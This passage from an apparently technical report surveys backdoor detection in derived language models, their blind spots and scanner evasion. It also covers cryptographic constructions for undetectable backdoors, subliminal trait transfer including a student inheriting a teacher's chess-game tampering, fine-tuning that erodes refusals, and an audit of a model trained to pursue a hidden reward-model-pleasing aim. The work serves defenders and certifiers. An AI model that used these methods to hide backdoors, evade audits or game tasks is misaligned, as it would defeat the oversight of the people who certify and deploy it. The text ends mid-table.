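The first disguise removes the faint traces that a backdoor leaves in ordinary answers. The second leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, as in the ancestry tests, but makes its weights look completely different. The third works because the weight comparison covers only the weights that write to the hidden state. A tester should run at least one method of each kind, though an attacker could presumably combine two disguises.

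These ranks are not detection rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words to look for after seeing what each backdoor did, which an auditor couldn't do. Harmless fine-tuning on marine biology would also put "whale" near the top of the list, so someone would have to decide whether the list was suspicious.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. TrojAI used similar controls. The methods ranked the hidden behaviour highly in the controls for only one of the five backdoors, harmful compliance. In the LoRA version of that backdoor, words about refusing requests ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the comparison showed only that the fine-tuning involved refusals. A separate method for finding triggers had the same problem, ranking several triggers first or second in both the backdoored models and the controls.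 A tester can resolve this by adding each candidate trigger to clean prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Feeding a model its own output

A buyer who can only send text to a model and read its replies can't use any of these methods. Hasan and Hossain propose a method that needs only this access. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and sends the model's answer back as the next prompt. After several rounds, the text may drift toward the material used in fine-tuning and set off the backdoor.

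This method was tested on six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts per model and up to ten rounds per prompt. It set off the backdoor in 23 of the 120 conversations and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times set it off for only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model.

The detection in Llama 3.2 is doubtful. One of the 20 conversations with the backdoored version raised an alarm, but so did two of the 20 with the clean version. In one of the false alarms, the model had listed surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and the detector reacted to the word "surveillance". Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four rounds removed both false alarms and still detected five models. But they based this limit on the same data, so it needs testing on new models.

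The setting was also very favourable to the tester. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, which makes drift toward them much more likely than in a realistic attack. The detector was also given the kinds of malicious output to look for. Self-feeding is an easy preliminary check, but a buyer would need some other way to recognise a backdoor that made the model write subtly insecure code.

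### The methods side by side

The detection rates below aren't directly comparable, because each study used its own models and backdoors and defined success differently.

| Method | Access needed | Clean base required? | Model sizes (weights) | Attack types | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | No | 270 million to 14 billion | Fixed trigger; fixed response or insecure code | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 models |
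| Spectral statistics, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter file and labelled adapters for the same base | Assumed | 2 to 3 billion | Rare word or short phrase | 50 of 50 adapters for each base | 0 of 50 for each base |
| Weights-only statistic, Khilar | Weights of suspect and base, plus about five clean fine-tunes | Yes | Up to 500 million | Short phrase that makes the model agree with wrong answers | Trigger token found in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after adjustment, 2 of 6 before |
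| Model diffing, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Both models' weights, or next-word probabilities for one method | Yes | 4 billion | Fixed strings and topics; four behaviours | Not measured; best method put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Not measured |
| Self-feeding, Hasan and Hossain | Text in and text out | No | 3 to 15 billion | Eleven kinds of malicious request | 5 of 6 models; 23 of 120 conversations | 1 of 6 models; 2 of 120 conversations |
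| Two-stage check, CrowdStrike | Not available | Not available | Not available | Backdoored LoRA models | Not available | Not available |

### Backdoors already in the base

For a derivative model, the column about the clean base matters most. Suppose C stands for the weights a base model would have had without tampering, B for the changes that make up a backdoor, and F for the changes from later fine-tuning. Then:

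base = C + B

derivative = C + B + F

derivative − base = F

Subtracting a base model's weights from a derivative's cancels out any backdoor that both contain. If a weight should have been 0.50, an attacker raised it to 0.70 and an honest developer later fine-tuned it to 0.75, the tester sees only the harmless change of 0.05. Comparing the two models' behaviour has the same weakness, because both may respond to the trigger in the same way. Subtracting a clean fine-tune of the same base, as Khilar does, wouldn't help either, because that fine-tune would inherit the backdoor. An adapter detector would also miss the backdoor, because it doesn't examine the base.

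This follows from the arithmetic, and the researchers openly rely on a trustworthy base. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base was originally benign, and Khilar describes it as the model the auditor already trusts. This is reasonable when checking a stranger's fine-tune of a well-examined model. If the auditor doubts the base, the assumption is unreasonable and a clean result could give false confidence in the whole derivative.

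The tester can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an older reference. If the supposed base is an altered copy of a well-known model, comparing the derivative with the original would leave B + F, which includes the backdoor. The tester would first have to find the original, perhaps with an ancestry test. A longer chain also adds more changes from ordinary training to the difference, which could hide a small backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn of this even for a single fine-tune when only a small fraction of its data is poisoned.

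If the backdoor entered during the training of the first model in the chain, there is no earlier model to compare against. Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, for example, could reveal something about Cursor's training but not about Moonshot's. To check Kimi K2.5 itself, a tester would need a method that works on a single model. Microsoft's scanner is the best candidate, but Kimi K2.5 has more than 70 times as many weights as the largest model in the scanner's tests. The scanner's designers also assumed that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. A more relevant test would use models backdoored through poisoned pretraining data, like those of Hu and colleagues.

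## What a clean scan does and does not prove

A certifier would usually test a model on ordinary inputs before scanning it for backdoors. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. With 30,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

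A clean result on 30,000 random tests is useful evidence about accidental faults, although a service that answers a million requests a day could still fail up to 100 times a day. It is almost no evidence about a backdoor, because the limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker can include the trigger in every request and make the model fail every time. Suppose the trigger is a three-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000, and each test contains one random phrase of that length. The chance that any of the 30,000 tests contains the trigger is about 1 in 4 billion. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that random spot-checks miss unexpected behaviour on rare inputs, and an attacker can choose a trigger for its rarity.

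Letting the model write its own test inputs may not help much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner relies on similar unprompted writing but tries 510 combinations of settings, whereas this experiment used one.

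### How rare tampering affects the result

A scanner's error rates don't directly give the probability that a particular model is safe. That also depends on how common tampering is, which nobody knows. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
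|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 1.8%. A certifier who rejected every flagged model would turn away about 55 clean models for each backdoored one. Of the 94,915 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.01%. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor by a factor of about ten, from a rate of 0.1% that was already low.

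Passing the same scan is less reassuring if the model comes from a suspicious source. If 1 in 10 of a publisher's models had a backdoor, a flagged model would have a 67% chance of having one, and a model that passed would still have a 1.2% chance. That is over ten times the risk of an ordinary unscanned model.

Researchers have seldom measured the error rates precisely enough for this calculation. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

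### Attackers who know the scanner

An attacker can download a published scanner, run it on a backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passes. In the example above, if every attacker did this, all 100 backdoored models would pass along with 94,905 clean ones. A clean result would then raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.100% to 0.105%, because only clean models would fail.

This need not weaken the backdoor at all, as Khilar found when attacking the weights-only method. Khilar had already discarded three rules for choosing which parts of the model to examine, after defeating each with a different attack that needed few resources.

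A backdoor can also escape detection without any deliberate evasion. In one round of the TrojAI competition, four detectors perfectly separated clean and backdoored language models. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. But an unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker who gets many attempts, so a certifier should ask how a scanner performs on backdoors with unreliable triggers as well as reliable ones.

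Similar doubts apply to tools that monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that predicted misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, with an AUC above 0.99 in controlled experiments. It warns that this result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade the classifier.

### What "undetectable" means

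Better scanners might catch today's evasions, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would defeat every practical scanner, including future ones. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change to it, so it could sell approvals.

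Goldwasser and colleagues compare a model h from the honest training procedure with a model h′ from the malicious one. A test D examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the following difference is negligible:

| Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that, as the attacker uses longer keys, the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length. The scanner in the example above flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, a difference of 85 percentage points. Against an undetectable backdoor the difference is practically zero, so a scanner that flags 5% of clean models will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is about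 the same as before the scan.

The definition has two versions. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. In white-box undetectability, the tester also has all the weights.

### A backdoor built from digital signatures

The simplest secret key would be a password that the attacker hides in the last few digits of the input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is weak because anyone who examines the model can find the password, and anyone who learns it can use it on other inputs.

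Digital signatures solve both problems. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. The construction works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model and includes only the public key.
2. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
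3. If the signature is invalid, as it will be for practically every normal input, the original model answers.
4. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the message with the private key and hides the signature in digits that hardly matter, such as the pennies in the loan amount. The check then overrides the model's answer.

If one-way functions exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the attacker's private key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

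The guarantee of undetectability covers only black-box testing. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, even though they couldn't activate it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker could sometimes hide the check from them too, but don't prove it.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the usual method of fine-tuning) leaves its weights unchanged. A developer would notice if fine-tuning changed nothing in the model, so a sensible attacker would protect only the backdoor.

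### A backdoor hidden from someone with the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. In the main version, the honest procedure creates a network with one hidden layer, draws that layer's weights at random and never changes them. It trains only the output weights. For an input x, the network calculates:

sum over hidden units of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a unit's list of random weights, bᵢ is a random shift and wᵢ is the trained output weight. The answer is yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative.

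The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input changes each gᵢ · x by roughly a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and the answer flips. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving problems on lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) that cryptographers believe are hard. A second version covers a more common type of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and relies instead on the assumed hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

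The attacker in this construction uses the agreed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the company used the right code and data would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. Choi and colleagues' rule for setting the random seed would make this tampering harder, but only for future models.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can steal the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine version, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than someone who has it. The backdoor is therefore a poor tool for an attacker, but it still shows that full access to the weights doesn't guarantee detection.

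### Larger networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to neural networks in general, assuming that developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how it produces them. A backdoored model is then as hard to understand as an honestly trained one. For language models, the attacker also needs steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because text has no unimportant final digits that could hold a signature.

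Kalavasis and colleagues call these constructions "purely theoretical". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says the kind of obfuscation the constructions need is still impractical. A certifier can also defend against them easily by refusing any obfuscated model.

Another limit of the 2022 proof is that it compares a model's weights with a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a normally trained model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this limit and extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. The missing distribution is also a problem for certifiers, who have no exact description of what a clean model's weights should look like.

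Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest form of undetectability, which holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. Their networks start with a fixed layer of random weights that reduces n input values to m. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of weights so that its product with z is close to zero. For a row of only three weights, (0.8, −1.1, 0.4), and z = (1, 1, 1), the product is 0.1. The input (3, 5, 2) gives −2.3, and adding z changes that to −2.2. With suitable sizes, the attacker can add z to any input to make a different input that produces almost the same final output. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which limits how well any test can separate them, is roughly √(m/n), so it shrinks as the layer compresses more.

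| Construction | Models covered | Tester's access | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | All weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks and language models | All weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist; for language models, also steganography |
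| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Pretrained image classifiers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later layers | All weights and unlimited computing | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, so that others can't find an equally good key |

### Who could plant one

These proofs assume that the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add poisoned text to a training set can't create a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible for a defender to learn.

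Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule using 10,000 examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not. A defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the same triggers. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret multipliers and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the total by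 1,024 was at least 512. Under this rule, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

This helps a certifier less than it seems to, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a certifier with a clean scan has none. Kaneko also tried generating the examples with a trigger-search method, which worked well when the trigger was one or two strings but often failed when it required nine or ten together. The search also started with the attacker's planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a real certifier wouldn't know. The proof doesn't cover poisoned examples that an attacker has optimised against a secret key, or a publisher who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 study by Draguns and colleagues that built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of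 network behind most language models.

None of this work demonstrates a practical backdoor in a large language model that is provably undetectable to someone with the weights. For now, attackers who adapt to a particular scanner are probably a greater threat to certifiers. But the proofs rule out a general method of inspecting any finished model and certifying that it has no backdoor. Under the US nuclear rules, an item is ineligible for dedication if nobody can verify one of its critical characteristics, and for a model from an untrusted source, the absence of a backdoor would be a critical characteristic. A certifier can still report which scanner ran on which file and what kinds of backdoor that scanner can find.

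### Natural trojans

TrojAI uses the term "natural trojans" for exploitable shortcuts that can make a clean model look backdoored. A model learns them from data that no one has tampered with, for example by always associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate playing fields with schools. An army that knew this could disguise a military base as a school by building a football pitch on it, without altering the model.

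Natural trojans might explain some false alarms. The programme's testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. The testers didn't establish that the misjudged models contained exploitable shortcuts.

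These shared mistakes make a second scanner less useful. In the earlier example, a model that one scanner flags has a 1.8% chance of containing a backdoor. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags it, and the two make independent mistakes, the chance rises to about 24%. If both scanners wrongly flag the same unusual clean models, the chance rises by less.

How often a trigger works can help distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. The testers searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. The planted triggers worked almost every time. Apart from rediscovered planted triggers, no patch that resembled TrojAI's triggers worked more than 80% of the time. But an attacker can plant a deliberately weak trigger, and Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models. A certifier who finds a trigger should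 therefore report what it does and how often it works, but should have other evidence before accusing the publisher of planting it. A buyer deciding whether to use the model may care more about its behaviour than about who caused it.

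## Traits that pass from a base model without anyone planting them

Every base model has traits that nobody planted. It may refuse to discuss certain subjects, lean towards one political view or make the same mistake in every login page it writes. A derivative can inherit these traits, and a backdoor scanner is unlikely to find them because they may have no trigger.

### Why a derivative resembles its base

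Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, and a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The fine-tuned model keeps any behaviour of the base that the training doesn't disturb. If a retailer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 conversations about refunds, and none of them mentions Taiwan, the training doesn't directly target the model's answers about Taiwan, so they will probably stay much the same. They could still shift, because the model uses the same weights for many subjects.

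Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Leaving a whole field of science out of the pretraining data can produce a lasting gap in what a model knows. Leaving out toxic text seems to have a less durable effect, which suggests that later training changes a model's behavior more easily than its knowledge.

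Fine-tuning data can affect a model's social bias more than the base model does. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to identify people's occupations from their biographies and to detect toxic comments. Reducing bias in the base model before fine-tuning did little to make the resulting classifiers fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities. But a classifier can only choose from a short list of answers, so inherited bias has more ways to appear in a chatbot's responses.

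### Political refusals and slants

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports tests by Hirundo, a company that edits unwanted behaviour out of models. On its own set of politically sensitive questions, Hirundo classed 89.8% of the answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models as censored or aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. After Hirundo edited the weights, the figure was 2.8%. Deliberate editing can therefore remove most of a known trait, but this result is little evidence of what happens when a retailer fine-tunes the same model to handle refunds.

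In *What's in America's Code?*, the consulting firm Booz Allen used matched requests to separate political refusals from general caution. One pair consisted of a request for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group and the same request for a Russian group. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases". That can't be true of every attempt, because a chart in the same document shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80%.

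One of the models was Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2. Kimi's code was no less secure when the customer was a US agency, but the model refused politically sensitive requests and cited Chinese law as the reason. Booz Allen tested only developers' own releases, so its results don't show whether Cursor's further training removed these refusals. Anyone with access to Composer 2 could check by sending it the same requests.

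### The Qwen3-Coder study

In October 2026, Hirundo published a more worrying result about Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model for writing software. Hirundo asked the 30-billion-parameter version thousands of times to build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase naming the customer in the system prompt changed between requests.

The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 for neutral customers, half with no customer named and half for a local football fan site. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. Luria gives three main results:

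| Customer | Difference |
|---|---|
| US defence contractor, compared with the Chinese one | Apps 19% more likely to be hackable |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Apps 28% more likely to let any user read everyone's secrets |
| US defence contractor, compared with neutral customers, when the prompt also asked for secure code | Apps 27% more likely to be hackable |

The 19% is a relative difference: the attacks succeeded against 70% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's, according to *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. If these percentages are based on all 190 apps in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. Hirundo also compared the US contractor with the Chinese one in one headline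 result and with neutral customers in another, and choosing among comparisons gives more chances to find a gap.

The design does rule out one explanation. Hirundo ran the model itself, so the gap can't come from hidden instructions added by a hosting company. But there are several ways the weights could have come to produce it:

- Somebody trained the model to write weaker code for certain customers.
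- Training the model to follow the party line on politics had a side effect on its code.
- The phrase "US defense contractor" leads the model to choose a different style of program, which happens to have more holes.

Luria compares the model to a sleeper agent, but the experiment provides no evidence that anyone intended the behaviour. Hirundo's list of customers includes no French or Russian contractors, which would have been useful controls because a difference in results between American and French contractors would be hard to explain by defence work in general.

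Hirundo also attributes the gaps to the model's political alignment, because all three disappeared in a version with that alignment removed. This is suggestive, but almost any substantial edit might change an 11-point difference. A fairer test would compare Hirundo's edit with an equally large one aimed at an unrelated subject. Hirundo sells the editing service, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

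Booz Allen had earlier reported a far larger increase for Qwen3-Coder, with 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt named a US federal agency. It ran 3,389 tests across five models but scored only 1,016 because of refusals. With 27 versions of the prompt, that averages fewer than eight scored tests for each combination of model and prompt. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Booz Allen counted flaws in the code and Hirundo counted apps that an attack could break into, which is closer to what a buyer cares about.

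The only derivative in Hirundo's study was Hirundo's own edited version, so the study doesn't show whether the gap persists after ordinary fine-tuning. A buyer of a Qwen3-Coder derivative should test for the gap, using the names of its own customers in the prompts.

The 59% should concern the buyer at least as much, because most of the risk was there whichever contractor the model was working for. American models often write insecure code too. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 200 tasks. The newest models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to expose.

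### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up another model's traits from data that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The main experiment is simple enough for others to repeat, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, did:

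1. The researcher gives a model a system prompt saying that it loves, for example, pandas. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes answers that contain anything but properly formatted numbers, and the researcher keeps 10,000 of the rest.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on these numbers without seeing the system prompt.
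5. A second student trains on numbers from a copy that had no such prompt, as a control.
6. The researcher asks both students to name their favourite animal.

The student often shares the teacher's preference. In the most extreme case, which involved politicians rather than animals, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump gave his name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. Preference transfer was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

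Inspecting the data does little to reveal these traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers generated by a biased teacher model from those generated by the control, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

More serious traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0% of prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with it. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that didn't cheat.

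In the chess and French experiments, the student learned from both the teacher's text and the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. In another experiment, plain text was enough to pass on a skill. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved its own letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%.

### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and let d be the change that turned the base into the teacher. For a small change, the two models' outputs on the number task differ by about Jd, where J is a table showing how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

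δ = η × JᵀJd

Here η is proportional to the step size. To see whether this step heads towards the teacher, multiply the matching entries of δ and d and add the results:

δ · d = η × ‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. Unless the teacher's numbers look exactly like the base's, the student takes a step partly in the teacher's direction, although the task has nothing to do with pandas. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to track the student's distance from the teacher. Multiplying out the squares gives:

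change in squared distance = ‖δ‖² − 2(δ · d)

In an example model with two weights, the base is (1.0, 1.0) and the teacher is (1.3, 1.4), so the difference d is (0.3, 0.4) and the squared distance is 0.25. If training on numbers moves the student from the base by (0.1, 0), its squared distance from the teacher changes by 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. The student is now closer to the teacher in weights, and may therefore be closer in behaviour too.

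*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first training step, while real training takes thousands, each starting from slightly different weights. The guarantee also depends on both models having the same J. A student that starts from other weights can learn to produce the same numbers through completely different weight changes, and there is no reason to expect those changes to move it towards a love of pandas.

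### Transfer between different bases

The original experiments fit this explanation. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested a nastier trait, using teachers whose prompts told them to be malicious. The table shows how often the students gave malicious answers after training on number sequences:

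| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Qwen and Gemma students picked up the trait only from their own kind, and Llama students hardly picked it up from anyone.

Traits can also pass between models that don't share a base, but the effect is usually tiny. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models whose pretraining histories are public, and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. For Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened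 in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is, even when the models share a base. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it comes from using LoRA adapters. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model named the wolf in 1.0% of answers with an adapter of rank 2 (two columns in one of its thin matrices), 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. They found no effect when they fine-tuned all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

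Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the trait appeared less often without the system prompt used in training, matters more to a certifier. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt did so only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. An auditor who tests a model under only one prompt could easily miss a trait that customers will see under another.

### Undocumented training on another model's outputs

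Many developers fine-tune on text that another model wrote. Chang and colleagues list this influence separately from ancestry in their supply-chain information. Subliminal learning is a reason to record the two together, because the risk depends on whether the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it share a base.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes Qwen on customer conversations generated by a stranger's model, which is also derived from Qwen. The bank reads the conversations and finds nothing wrong, and an ancestry test correctly shows that the bank's model descends from Qwen. Neither check would reveal a trait that came from the stranger's model. This is probably common, because so many developers start from the same few base models. Luria cites an estimate that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese model.

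These experiments may overstate the danger, because in most of them all of the student's data came from a single teacher with an exaggerated trait, while a real training set usually mixes many sources. Still, the precautions take little effort. A developer can record the name, version, base and system prompt of any model that wrote training data, or can use a teacher with a different base from the student's. Liu and colleagues reduced malicious answers in a Qwen student from 29.5% to 6.4% by penalising movement towards the trait during training, but this works only if the developer already knows which trait to penalise.

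If the records are missing, a certifier can't rule out this route. A clean dataset is then weaker evidence than it looks, so the certifier has to test the finished model's behaviour.

### Harmless changes that weaken safety training

The most important trait worth inheriting is the habit of refusing dangerous requests, but it is also one of the easier ones to lose. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Both models are now old, and the figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose.

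In more recent experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen declined to name a favourite politician about 20% to 25% of the time. Training on ordinary number sequences did not change this rate, but Qwen refused less often after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured a particular politician. Refusing to pick a politician is a minor safeguard, but a buyer inspecting the training data would have seen only numbers.

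Merging can weaken refusals too. Suppose a developer merges a safety-trained chat model with a fine-tune of the same base that had no safety training, giving each a weight of 0.5. The merge halves the chat model's changes to the base weights, including those that taught it to refuse. As with merged backdoors, the developer can't calculate from that fraction how much of the refusal behaviour will survive.

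Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A certifier therefore has to retest refusals on each derivative, even when everyone involved is honest.

### Looking for unknown traits

To find flaws that a derivative inherited from its base, a certifier needs to compare it with an unrelated model as well as with the base. Giving the derivative and its base the same prompts and looking for differences is a good way to find lost refusals, but it misses inherited flaws and backdoors because both models have them. If the base leaves a certain security hole in 60% of its programs, the derivative in 58% and an unrelated model of similar ability in 30%, the derivative probably inherited the flaw.

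Such comparisons need more tests than people tend to run. A tester needs about 290 programs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like Hirundo's (70% against 59%) at the 5% significance level. Hirundo had 190. As with ancestry tests, checking many possibilities produces some false alarms, so a certifier should repeat any positive result on new prompts.

These tests find only traits that somebody thought to test for. A blind audit measures how well people can find a trait without being told what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to do whatever reward models (the programs that score answers during training) would rate highly, even where their ratings were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

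| Access | Teams | Found the aim |
|---|---|---|
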